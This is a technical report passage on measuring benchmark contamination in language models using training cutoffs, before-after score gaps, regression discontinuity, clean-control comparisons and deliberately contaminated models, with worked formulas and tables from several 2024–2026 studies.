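Suppose a model scores 70% on older items and 60% on newer ones, and a = 1. If the training data might extend up to six months into a twelve-month "after" window, b lies between 0 and 0.5. The clean score is then between 50% and 60%, before allowing for sampling error. If b could be as high as 0.75, the lower limit falls to 30%. A range that wide suggests that the test needs newer items.

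### Fixing the date in advance

A tester who tries many dates can report the most convenient one. Arjmandi avoided this in his study of coding agents by freezing a registry of the models' cutoffs on June 24, 2026, before any scored run. The latest cutoff was January 31, 2026, for Claude Opus 4.8. He added 30 days and used only contest problems published after March 2. Using one date for all the models excludes some problems that would have been eligible for models with earlier cutoffs, but it gives every model the same test.

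Arjmandi writes that the registry rules out documented training exposure to the contest problems, but not "exposure through channels a cutoff registry cannot see". For example, if one of the developers had used problems from April in an undocumented round of post-training, neither the registry nor the 30-day margin would have detected it. Arjmandi also put canary strings in his private tasks but did not test whether the models could reproduce them.

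A wrong cutoff date would have only a limited effect on his main result. He was comparing the same model under two sets of agent software, and having already seen a problem would probably help the model under both, so most of the inflation in its scores would cancel out. The inflation would not cancel out in a comparison between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

### Assumed cutoffs

When a model has no published cutoff, *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of thumb and assumes a date three months before release. The paper looks for contaminated tasks in 159 leaderboard submissions on two bug-fixing benchmarks. It counts a task as contaminated if the model seems to have trained on the project and the fix was still in the project's code at the cutoff.

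The assumption is fairly harmless in their study. Most of the fixes date from before 2023 and nearly all the leading models have cutoffs in 2024 or later, so an error of a few months would relabel few tasks. The same error would matter much more in a test built from recent items. One can check the rule against models whose developers state a cutoff, using the dates listed in *ResearchBench*, a benchmark of scientific discovery (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), and those that Monis and colleagues give for GPT-5 mini.

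| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Three-month rule | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | June 2024 | March 2024 | 1 month early |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | July 2024 | October 2024 | July 2024 | None |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2024 | December 2024 | September 2024 | 3 months late |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | May 2024 | February 2024 | 4 months late |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | July 2024 | April 2024 | 6 months late |
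| GPT-5 mini | May 2024 | August 2025 | May 2025 | 12 months late |

The rule mostly errs on the late side, which is safe for a holdout. But for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the holdout would include a month of material from before the cutoff, and the late dates are only as reliable as the stated ones. Late dates can also cause a test to miss contamination. If a tester compared GPT-5 mini's scores on material from the twelve months before May 2025 with its scores on material from the twelve months after, all the material would postdate the model's stated cutoff. The expected gap between the scores would be zero even if the model had memorised every benchmark from 2023.

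Liu and colleagues had a similar problem when they checked their benchmark, which uses papers published from 2024 onwards. They repeated the tests on papers published after July 2024 and found similar scores, which they took as evidence that their method avoids contamination. On the task of identifying the earlier work that inspired a paper, GPT-4o went from 45.7% to 45.2% and DeepSeek-V3 from 44.8% to 43.8%.

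The GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 results are weak evidence about whether exposure raises scores. All the papers postdate GPT-4o's cutoff, so exposure could not have made its scores on the two sets differ. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has no listed cutoff. If its training data ran until shortly before its release, it could have included most of the papers in both sets, and the scores would again be similar however much exposure helped. The comparison is more informative for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose June 2024 cutoff falls near the dividing line between the sets. It scored about a point higher on the later papers, which is some evidence against a large effect of exposure for that model.

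### When nobody knows the cutoff

If the developer states no cutoff and nobody can estimate one, a tester can still say that items first published after the release of a fixed model version were not in that version's training data. For older items, both a and b are unknown. A flat result could mean that the model saw none of the items or all of them, so the tester should report the score and state that its contamination status is unknown. A sharp drop is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself establish a cutoff.

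Evidence about contamination in one model does not show whether another model is contaminated. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* compares results from before and after the stated training cutoff for GPT-4.1, but not for the Qwen2.5 models, which scored higher. The study therefore does not describe its benchmark as free of contamination, and it adds that even GPT-4.1's stated cutoff is not a list of everything in the training data.

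One benchmark's proposed remedy for an uncertain cutoff is to record timestamped copies of the model's weights, prompts and forecasts before the papers being predicted appear. The model cannot have memorised papers that do not yet exist, so the tester no longer needs to know the cutoff. The tester must then wait for results, because each forecast in the benchmark covers roughly the next four months of papers.

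## Why the gap can mislead in both directions

A before-after gap can appear when a model has seen none of the test items, and it can be missing when the model has seen many of them. The formulas in the previous section assumed that older and newer items were equally hard. Without that assumption,

expected gap = d(a − b) + r + h.

As before, d is the number of points that exposure adds on an exposed item, and a and b are the exposed shares of the older and newer items. The term r is the model's advantage on older items from legitimate knowledge, and h is its advantage from those items being easier. Both r and h can be negative. A 10-point gap could therefore come entirely from contamination or have nothing to do with it. There could also be no gap if contamination added 10 points on the older items but the newer ones were 10 points easier.

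### Recency and difficulty drift

Recent knowledge can legitimately help a model more on items close to its training cutoff than on later ones. Suppose a model's training data ends in December, and someone asks it to forecast two parliamentary votes, one the following January and one in June. The model has seen neither result, but it knows where the parties stood in December. That is a better guide to January than to June, so the model will probably do better on the earlier vote. Recency should matter less for competition mathematics problems, because the methods for solving them don't go out of date.

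Difficulty drift is a change over time in how hard the items are. For example, contest organisers may set harder problems as contestants improve, or a benchmark that uses a language model to write its questions may switch models.

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) used language models to turn daily news articles into 31,510 questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024. Accuracy usually fell both before and after a model's training cutoff. If exposure to the news were all that mattered, accuracy would have stayed level until the cutoff and then fallen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a cutoff of April 2024, got 81.2% of the true-or-false questions right for 2020, 74.4% for 2023 and 64.3% for 2024. For the five models with known cutoffs, each tested on two question formats, the yearly decline was steeper after the cutoff in six of the ten cases.

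Thin coverage of recent news could explain part of the decline before the cutoff. But when Dai and colleagues let the models read the article behind each question, most still did worse on later articles, even though accuracy rose to around 90%. Remembering an event should add little when the article contains the answer. Dai and colleagues think the models' representations of language and the world had become outdated. Accuracy would also fall if the later questions were harder, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The models that wrote the questions changed in October 2024, but that affects only the last three months.

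The wording of text also changes over time, which can distort the results of a contamination test. Ravaut and colleagues describe methods that use a model's word probabilities to judge whether it trained on a given text. These methods seemed to work when researchers compared training text with text written after the cutoff. One group then replaced the training text with text from the same dataset that had been held back from training. The methods still separated it from the newer text, with a score of 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. They were detecting the age of the text as well as, or instead of, its presence in the training data.

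Human results on the same questions help check for difficulty drift. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares humans and models on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The human forecasters averaged 0.232 on questions from before the models' cutoffs and 0.243 on later ones. The models averaged 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones.

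The models' scores also worsened at different times. GPT-5.1's rose by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its January 2025 cutoff. Difficulty drift is an unlikely explanation, because if the questions had suddenly become harder, both models and the human forecasters should have done worse at the same time. The human results do not rule out recency, because people could read current news throughout while the models could not. But the effect of recency should build up gradually, so it does not easily explain a sudden jump.

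### False alarms on ForecastBench

Recency can produce a gap even when every test item is newer than the cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* shows this with 1,646 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. The questions come from four prediction markets and forecasting sites, and all were resolved between July 2024 and July 2026. For each of five leading models, the paper keeps only the questions resolved at least 30 days after the model's stated cutoff, splits them at their median date, and compares the two halves as if the cutoff fell between them. If the stated cutoffs are right, none of the outcomes could have been in the training data, so a reliable contamination test should find no contamination.

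The score for each question is

s = (c − y)² − (p − y)²,

where c is the crowd's forecast, p is the model's forecast and y is the outcome. A positive score means that the model beat the crowd. Subtracting the model's loss from the crowd's allows for difficulty, at least to the extent that hard questions are hard for both.

Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half. The gaps for GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 were between 0.044 and 0.061. The largest gap is about what a forecaster would gain by saying 75% instead of 65% for every event that happened. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff, and its gap of 0.017 was not significant.

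*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* attributes the gaps to recency. MiniMax-M3's questions covered only March to July 2026, so its knowledge had less time to become outdated between the two halves. When all five models were scored on those months, their gaps fell to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. The size of the gap therefore seems to depend on how much time the test covers.

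The paper also takes this result as support for the stated cutoffs, arguing that a model with later training data would have kept its gap, but such a model could have lost it too. GPT-5.5's own test period began at the end of December 2025, so moving to the common period removed only January and February. If its training data had run to the end of February, that change would have closed the gap by removing the leaked questions. Similarly, GPT-5 came out almost a year after its stated cutoff, and the common period excludes every question from that interval.

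Recency is still a good explanation for why four models from three developers show the same pattern. A separate experiment in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* also provides direct evidence that background knowledge can have an effect of this size. A model's Brier score on a set of forecasting questions improved by 0.036 after further training on a mixture of general text and news-style documents about those questions, with the outcomes removed.

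### Why scores alone cannot measure leakage

The same paper proves that, without further assumptions, scores from before and after a cutoff cannot show how much leakage improved a model's results. The proof is short. Call the model's average loss without leaked information its honest loss. Then, for any group of questions,

observed loss = honest loss − leakage.

1. After the cutoff, leakage is zero, so the observed loss is the honest loss.
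2. Before the cutoff, the scores show only the difference between the two. An observed loss of 0.10 could be an honest loss of 0.10 with no leakage, or an honest loss of 0.30 with leakage of 0.20.
3. The honest loss may differ on the two sides of the cutoff, because of recency or other differences between the questions. The result after the cutoff therefore does not fix the honest loss before it.
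4. A Brier score cannot exceed 1, so neither can the honest loss. Leakage can therefore be anything from zero to one minus the observed loss.

Suppose a model's average loss is 0.10 on questions from before the cutoff and 0.20 on later ones. All of these explanations fit:

| What might be true of the older questions | Honest loss | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| The model had better background knowledge for them | 0.10 | 0 |
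| They were as hard for the model as the newer ones | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| They were harder, and it would have done no better than saying 50% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| It would have been certain of the wrong answer every time | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Asking 100,000 questions instead of 100 would estimate the 0.10 more precisely but would not show which row is correct. A flat result is also ambiguous. If the observed loss were 0.20 on both sides, leakage could be anywhere from zero to 0.80.

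The last row is implausible, and a tester can narrow the range by adding a reasonable assumption. For example, if the model without leakage would do at least as well as always predicting 50%, leakage cannot exceed 0.15. Even then, the loss without leakage could be anywhere from one to two and a half times the measured loss.

The result also applies to accuracy. GPT-4's pass rates on older and newer Codeforces problems are, on their own, consistent with contamination explaining none of its success on the older problems, all of it, or anything in between. The GitHub counts strengthened the case for contamination because they were evidence other than the scores.

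*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* calls the standard before-after check "uninformative". This is too strong for how people use such checks, because the paper's proof allows uncontaminated performance to change by any amount at the cutoff, while in practice some changes are much more likely than others. For example, recency and harder problems were poor explanations for the collapse in DeepSeek's LeetCode scores. Still, the proof does mean that estimating contamination requires an assumption about what an uncontaminated model would have scored. A sharp, known cutoff or a second model that has not seen the items can help supply that assumption.

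### Contamination without a gap

Conversely, a flat or rising score is not evidence that a benchmark is clean. Scores on some benchmarks do not fall after the cutoff, and *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the way researchers write the questions explains this.

The researchers started with 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from these papers into problems that need more than five steps and have a single definite answer. GPT-4.1 removed trivial and duplicate problems, and the researchers checked the rest by hand, which left 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers. Monthly quotas kept the number of questions roughly equal from month to month. The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek without web search.

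In *Test of Time*, the models' accuracy was on average 2.19 percentage points higher on questions from after their cutoffs than on questions from before, although arXiv papers are common in training data and might be expected to help with the earlier questions. *Test of Time* subtracts the earlier score from the later one. This report does the reverse, so the gap here is −2.19 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.78 to −0.61.

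Zhang and colleagues suspected that o4-mini had changed the material so much that the models no longer recognised it. To test this, they had o4-mini blank out five meaningful terms in each abstract from 400 of the papers. On these fill-in-the-blank questions, three models did slightly better on papers from before the cutoff. The table shows their before-after gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Written questions, physics | Written questions, mathematics | Fill-in-the-blank |
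|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | −3.7 | −1.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −5.1 | −1.5 | 2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −2.5 | −4.1 | 1.5 |

The gaps were larger on abstracts from an earlier collection of mathematics papers, at 3.8 points for GPT-4o mini, 5.3 for Llama 3.1 405B and 3.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of question is fairly weak, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a sharp contrast. If half of the 2,000 blanks in the 400 abstracts come from each side of the cutoff, the margin of error on a gap is about 4 points, and it is larger after accounting for blanks in the same abstract being related. None of the three fill-in-the-blank gaps in the table is that large. Two other automatic measures of how closely the answers matched gave gaps of 2 points or less for these models, and one gap was slightly negative.

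The confidence interval for the rise on the written questions is also too narrow. Zhang and colleagues treat the eight models' results in two subjects as 16 independent observations. But the models answered the same questions, so a few easy physics problems near the end of the period could raise all their scores. The gap was negative for all eight models in physics, averaging −3.6 points, but it averaged only −0.8 in mathematics, where two models did better before the cutoff. With 787 physics questions divided evenly between the periods before and after the cutoff, and accuracy near 25%, each model's gap has a margin of error of about 6 points. Averaging over eight models does little to reduce the part of that error due to the choice of questions.

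The cutoffs are also uncertain. *Test of Time* uses October 2023 for the original DeepSeek-R1 and July 2024 for its May 2025 update, although both versions build on the same base model. If the original's training data also ran into 2024, it could have included some of the papers treated as newer than its cutoff, which would hide part of any contamination effect.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that changes in difficulty could have affected the results. They suggest that as the number of arXiv papers grows quickly, more of them may be trivial, which would make later questions easier. Equal monthly quotas do not prevent this, since they control the number of questions but not the kind of paper the questions come from. If exposure added 4 points to scores on the older questions and the newer ones were 6 points easier, the gap would be −2 points, close to the one they found.

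Recency could also explain some of the decline on the blanks. A model trained on a field's older vocabulary may be able to fill in a 2023 abstract that was not in its training data but do worse on a term that became common in 2025. Some blanks require neither memorization nor much knowledge of the field. One abstract in the study introduces "the [blank] Schur process" and gives the missing word two sentences later, in "the symplectic Schur process".

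### What rewriting does to memorised problems

The programming experiment in *Test of Time* avoids some of these difficulties by using two versions of each problem. Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to March 2024. The rewritten problems have new names, settings and test values, but the same algorithm solves them. In one example, a problem about finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target becomes one about finding two weights with a given total.

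GPT-4 and GPT-4o do worse on the newer problems in the original benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues report no clear decline on the rewritten ones. They show this as monthly curves and do not estimate the change in the gap. With about 36 problems a month, a monthly score near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points, so a moderate decline could be hard to see. The rewriting model also had to update the expected outputs, and any mistakes would add noise.

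If the decline really did disappear, rewriting may have hidden the contamination. The older problems would still be in the training data, but the gap would no longer reveal this, so a tester who relied on the gap would wrongly call the benchmark clean. Rewriting may instead have removed the advantage that memory gives. The model would have seen the original problem but be unable to use what it remembers, so its score on the rewritten version would fairly measure its ability. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* favours this second reading, but adds that a flat result alone cannot prove that a score is clean.

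These readings are compatible because a model can be exposed to a problem without its score being inflated. Under the definition used here, a rewritten problem is still contaminated if a close equivalent was in the training data, even if that exposure no longer helps the model. The missing gap is therefore a failure of the test for someone who wants to know what a developer trained on, but it may be reassuring to someone who wants an accurate score.

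When rewriting the problems reduces the gap between older and newer ones to zero, the accuracy levels can help show why. Suppose a model solves 60% of the older problems and 40% of the newer ones before rewriting. If it solves 40% of both groups afterward, the simplest explanation is that rewriting removed an advantage the model had from memory. If it solves 60% of both, rewriting probably made the newer problems easier, and the score on the older ones may still be inflated.

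Rewriting benchmark items does not always fully remove the advantage, since training Olmo 3 on rewritten MBPP and MuSR items still raised its scores on the originals.

A third experiment in *Test of Time* also gave a mixed result. Zhang and colleagues made multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's dated summaries of current events, then had o4-mini reword the questions but keep the answer options. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap shrank from 2.7 to 0.6 points, and GPT-4's went from 1.0 to −2.8, but GPT-4o mini's fell only from 7.6 to 5.0. A remaining gap makes sense for questions about news, because a model trained on reports of an event can still answer a reworded question about it.

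Zhang and colleagues also looked for a link between the questions and particular training documents. They used OLMo 2 7B Instruct, a model with public training data, and chose 40 arXiv papers that they knew were in that data. For each paper they made one fill-in-the-blank question and one written question. They then estimated which of 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, had most influence on the model's answer. The estimate for a document z is

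influence(z) ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the log probability of the answer given the question, and L is the model's loss on the document. The symbol ∇ means the direction in which changing the weights increases a quantity fastest. G approximates the curvature of the loss, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Influence is high when weight changes that make the model better at predicting the document also make the answer more likely.

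The source paper ranked first for 31 of the 40 fill-in-the-blank questions (77.5%) and 7 of the 40 written ones (17.5%). It was in the top three for all of the fill-in-the-blank questions and a quarter of the written ones. The difference is much too large to be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues see it as evidence that the models recall the source paper when they fill in blanks.

However, the formula gives a score for any document, whether or not the model trained on it. A fill-in-the-blank question repeats almost all of the paper's abstract, so the paper would probably rank near the top even for a model that had never seen it. Comparing the results with papers missing from the training data would have tested this. The experiment shows that the written questions are much less like their sources than the fill-in-the-blank questions are, which supports the idea that they are harder to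 recognise, but it does not show how much remembering the paper helped the model answer either kind of question.

### When newer questions look easier

*ORQA* finds a similar pattern but draws a more reassuring conclusion from it. Of its 15 models, 14 did at least as well on the newer questions as on the older ones. The 480 questions come from sources such as regulators and licensing boards.

Several of the gaps were large. Claude Opus 4.6 got 59.6% of the older questions right and 76.5% of the newer ones, a gap of −16.9 points. GPT-5.2's gap was −21.6 points. GPT-5.4's was −18.5 points, but its score on the newer questions came from only three questions, each attempted three times.

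Contamination normally raises scores on older questions, so it does not explain why a model would do so much better on newer ones. Unless the difference is due to chance, the two groups of questions probably differ in some other way. If the newer questions were 25 points easier for GPT-5.2, contamination could be adding more than 3 points to its score on the older ones without producing a positive gap. A large negative gap therefore suggests that the comparison may be unfair and is poor evidence that contamination is absent.

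The dates make the comparison even less reliable. *ORQA* could date only 219 of its questions, and 133 of those dates were assumed based on the website. Even an accurate date only shows when the source document appeared. One question is about the exposure limit for anaesthetic gases in veterinary work, and an agency can repeat a limit like that in new guidance long after first setting it. A model could have learned the answer from an older document, even though the question counts as new.

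*ORQA* also uses a January 2025 cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but Anthropic says their training data extends months past that date. Some of the sources *ORQA* treats as "newer" may therefore have been available for training.

The way *ORQA* selected its questions may even have turned contamination into a negative gap. To remove easy questions, it rejected any that GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all answered correctly without looking anything up. These models were more likely to have seen the older sources, so the filter may have removed many older questions that models could answer from memory, but fewer of the easy newer ones. The remaining older questions would then be unusually hard. *ORQA* plans to add questions from sources newer than every model's cutoff, but to detect contamination it would still need older questions selected independently of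 what models already knew.

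## Measuring the inflation with a known boundary or a clean control

If the cutoff is right, none of the newer items is exposed, and the formula for the before-after gap reduces to

expected gap = da + r + h.

The term da is the inflation, the average number of points that exposure adds on the older items. Recency (r) and difficulty drift (h) make up the rest. Economists have two standard methods for separating such effects. Regression discontinuity assumes that r and h build up gradually, so a sudden change at the cutoff must come from contamination. Difference-in-differences estimates r + h from a clean control, a second model that has not seen the items, and subtracts it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* applies both methods to recent models and to a model that its researchers contaminated on purpose.

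### A jump at the cutoff

Suppose recency alone makes a model's accuracy fall by 1 point for each month later an item is dated. If a tester compares items from the twelve months before the cutoff with items from the twelve months after it, the gap is 12 points because the average dates are a year apart. With three months on each side, the gap is 3 points. If the tester fits a straight line to the scores on each side and compares the lines at the cutoff, this gap disappears. A gap due to contamination would remain, because the model could have seen an answer published the day before the cutoff but not one published the day after.

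The regression for the two lines is

score = β₀ + β₁ × before + β₂ × t + β₃ × (t × before),

where t is the number of days from the cutoff to the item's date and "before" is 1 for older items and 0 for newer ones. The jump is β₁. Testers usually keep only items within a few months of the cutoff and give the closest ones the most weight.

The method needs an accurate cutoff, and it assumes that the model's uncontaminated performance does not jump on the same date. That assumption would fail if, for instance, the benchmark switched to harder sources in the month of the cutoff. The measured jump can be too small if the training data contains little about the last weeks before the cutoff. It can also be too small if some outcomes are nearly certain before they happen, such as the result of an election with one-sided polls, because a model can legitimately get these right just after the cutoff.

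The jump measures leakage only near the cutoff. To estimate leakage for all the older items, a tester has to extend the trend in the newer scores backwards and assume it still holds. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* did this on LiveCodeBench, and the estimated inflation for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −17.5 to +10.2 points, depending on the curve and the period used to fit it.

The most useful check is to repeat the calculation at placebo dates, where the model has no cutoff and the jump should be close to zero. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) applies a similar check to a different test, of whether a model's forecasts are more informative where it shows stronger signs of memory. The tester repeats the analysis on outcomes from after the cutoff, where that link should vanish.

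### Subtracting a clean control's change

Difference-in-differences uses two before-after gaps:

inflation = tested model's gap − control's gap

adjusted score = tested model's score on older items − inflation.

For a loss such as the Brier score, where lower is better, the tester adds the inflation instead. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Older items | Newer items | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
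| Tested model | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| Clean control | 60% | 52% | 8 |

The control has seen none of the items, so its 8-point drop must come from recency or harder questions. The inflation is 20 − 8 = 12 points, and the adjusted score is 58%. The tested model's 70% cancels out of this calculation, since

70 − [(70 − 50) − (60 − 52)] = 50 + 8 = 58.

The adjusted score is therefore the model's score on the newer items plus the control's drop. If there are 300 items on each side and exactly one of the two models is correct on 40% of them, the inflation is 12 ± 10 points and the adjusted score is 58 ± 9%.

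Both models need to be tested on the same older and newer items. Without contamination, the gap between a model's scores on the older and newer items would have to be the same for the control as for the tested model. The control can be weaker overall, because a constant difference in ability cancels when one gap is subtracted from the other.

A weak control usually makes the inflation look too large. If a model knows little about current events, its forecasts get only slightly worse as the events get further from its cutoff. Its gap is then close to zero, so subtracting it leaves the effect of recency in the tested model's estimate. In a forecasting test of Qwen3.5, *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* estimated an inflation of 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control and 0.055 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, although neither was significantly above zero. The original GPT-4 is too old to have seen any of the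 LiveCodeBench problems, but using it as the control gives estimates of 14.5 to 16.8 points for GPT-4o, whereas controls from 2025 give about 9 points at the cutoff. A control that is more sensitive to recency than the tested model makes the inflation look too small and can hide leakage.

Testers can compare the two models on items new to both. If the tested model's advantage on those items changes by s points a month, the bias in the estimate is about −s × Δt, where Δt is the number of months between the average dates of the newer and older items. For Qwen3.5 and GPT-5, s was −0.0149 and Δt was 9.5, which implies a bias of +0.14, seven times the estimated inflation of 0.020. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* points out that a bias in this direction would not hide leakage. But subtracting all of it would leave an inflation of −0.12, so GPT-5 was probably a poor match, even though the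 researchers had chosen it by a fixed rule before seeing the result.

Good controls are hard to find for older benchmarks, because nearly every current model is newer than the benchmark. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared the dates of 12 models and 11 benchmarks and found that nine of the benchmarks had no clean model. In a larger set of 69 models, only a few old, weak ones were clean. With these as controls, the estimated effect of exposure on GSM8K was positive or negative depending on how they weighted the questions. They got a stable estimate only from a benchmark released midway through the range of cutoffs, where the clean and exposed models had similar ability.

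Researchers can also train a control themselves. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built chat models using only text from before a fixed date. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a new model from scratch for each year, on about 100 billion tokens. These models are clean by design but much weaker than leading commercial models, so using one as the control for a leading model risks the same upward bias. He and colleagues describe their models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound on how well a model can forecast without leakage.

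Measuring a jump at the tested model's cutoff requires a less strict control. A newer model that has seen every item can serve as the control if it was equally exposed to items from before and after that cutoff, because its own leakage then cancels out.

### What a partial memory is worth

A model may remember an outcome only vaguely, and under the Brier score even a vague memory helps a great deal. Let H be the forecast the model would make from legitimate knowledge and Y the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Suppose memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome:

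P = (1 − w)H + wY.

1. Subtracting Y from both sides gives P − Y = (1 − w)(H − Y).
2. Squaring gives a Brier score of (1 − w)² × b₀, where b₀ = (H − Y)² is the honest error.
3. The gain is the honest error minus this score: b₀ − (1 − w)² × b₀ = b₀ × w(2 − w).

If a model would give 40% to an event without remembering that it happened, b₀ is 0.36. A memory with w = 0.5 raises the forecast to 70% and lowers the score to 0.09. That reduction of 0.27 is 75% of what a perfect memory would produce, and a memory with w = 0.3 produces 51%. Partial memory has such a large effect because the score squares the error, so the first part of a correction lowers the score more than later parts of the same size.

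The gain also depends on how wrong the model would have been without the memory. If its forecast without it were 90%, the same half-memory would improve the score by only 0.0075. A model could therefore gain more from having seen a few surprising outcomes than from having seen most of the outcomes in a benchmark that was easy to predict.

This law assumes that memory never pushes the model toward a wrong answer, and the w(2 − w) factor applies only to the Brier score. In a programming test, suppose the model reproduces a remembered solution with probability w and otherwise attempts the problem without recall, with a success rate of p₀. Memory then raises the expected success rate by w(1 − p₀), which is proportional to w.

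### Models with known contamination

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that differ only in text inserted into one model's web corpus. The inserted text included benchmark questions and their answers. The researchers randomly assigned the questions to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times and removed matching text from the rest of the corpus.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* estimates the inflation on four benchmarks from the published results for the largest pair of contaminated and clean models (8 billion parameters, 500 billion training tokens). For each number of copies of a question in the contaminated model's training data, it subtracts the clean model's accuracy from the contaminated model's, then subtracts the same difference for questions with no copies.

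| Copies of each question | Gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 20.7 |
| 64 | 38.0 |
| 256 | 40.3 |

Sixteen copies raised accuracy by about 21 points, even though all the inserted text made up only 0.016% of the training data. The figures for one and four copies are less certain, because the clean model's accuracy varied by up to 5 points between the groups of questions.

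Memorization depends on when the text appears in training as well as on the number of copies. When Wei and colleagues inserted the text only in the first quarter of training, a smaller model had forgotten it by the end. Text inserted in the last quarter was memorized more strongly than text spread throughout training.

A model that has to write out a full solution may need many more copies of a test before contamination raises its score. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores stayed near the uncontaminated level with ten or fewer copies and reached their ceiling at about 100. Their largest model had only 344 million parameters, so model size may explain some of the difference from Hubble.

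In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), models that saw five copies of a test set during pre-training improved sharply at first, then fell back to the level of clean models. Post-training could widen the gap again, and for most of the models, training on example answers widened it more than reinforcement learning did. A tester who finds no inflation in a base model therefore can't assume that the post-trained model has none.

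None of these experiments involves dates. To test the jump method, *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* used two copies of a Qwen3.5 base model and 988 forecasting questions, all resolved before an artificial cutoff in April 2026. Both copies trained on the same 95 million tokens of general text, mixed with news-style documents about the questions. The documents stated the outcomes for one copy and had them removed for the other. The number of documents per question varied randomly from 0 to 64.

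The twin whose training data included the outcomes had a jump of 0.052 at the artificial cutoff. The clean twin's jump was 0.012, within the margin of error. At a placebo date 120 days earlier, the jump was −0.014. The method therefore located the planted leakage at the right date, and the background knowledge that improved the clean twin's forecasts did not produce a significant jump.

But the jump was a poor measure of the size of the leakage. Comparing the twins question by question shows that reading the outcomes improved the score by only 0.024 on average. Most of the stated outcomes (83%) were "no", so the contaminated twin became more likely to answer "no" to everything. This did little harm on the older questions, where "no" was usually right, but worsened its score by 0.028 on the newer ones, where 35.5% of the answers were "yes". Because contamination improved the score on older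 questions and worsened it on newer ones, subtracting the clean twin's jump still leaves 0.040, well above the true gain of 0.024. An adjusted score based on this figure would make the model look worse than it is, because it would treat the poor results on newer questions as the model's real ability.

The experiment partly supports the law for partial memory. The estimated w, based on how far the forecasts moved, was about 0.24 with one document per question and 0.42 with 64. When the questions were sorted into ten groups by difficulty and number of documents, the law's predictions fell within the margin of error for seven groups. With 64 documents, the gain rose from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The law had predicted a larger gain on the hardest fifth, where the model made less use of what it had read.

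### LeakScale

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measures the effect of exposure without any difference in difficulty between exposed and unexposed items. The benchmark has 2,048 small programming tasks, half in SQLite and half in Python. Each task leaves out one value, such as a threshold, and offers four candidates. The right one is arbitrary, so a model that has not seen the answer can only guess and should score 25%. Singh ran all four versions of each program and kept the task only if exactly one passed every hidden test.

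For each base model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights), one on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the remaining half. Each task therefore has one score from a model trained on its answer and one from a model that wasn't, and the inflation is the average difference between the two scores.

| Model | Language | Unexposed | Exposed | Gain in points | Gain on reworded tasks |
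|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQLite | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQLite | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 |

All four gains are statistically significant, and rewording barely changed them. A third version of each task, with renamed tables or fields, still gave gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points. This makes sense because every version kept the task's unique key, which the model could use to recall the answer even when the surrounding words changed.

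The design provides strong evidence that exposure caused the gains, but their size is a poor guide to the effect on ordinary benchmarks. The models were trained on each answer 64 times, in two formats, shortly before the test, and still picked the wrong value more than half the time. An arbitrary value attached to a random key is also harder to learn than the solution to a sensible problem. Singh trained only one adapter for each combination of model, language and half of the tasks, so the margins of error exclude variation between training runs.

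### Audits on programming problems

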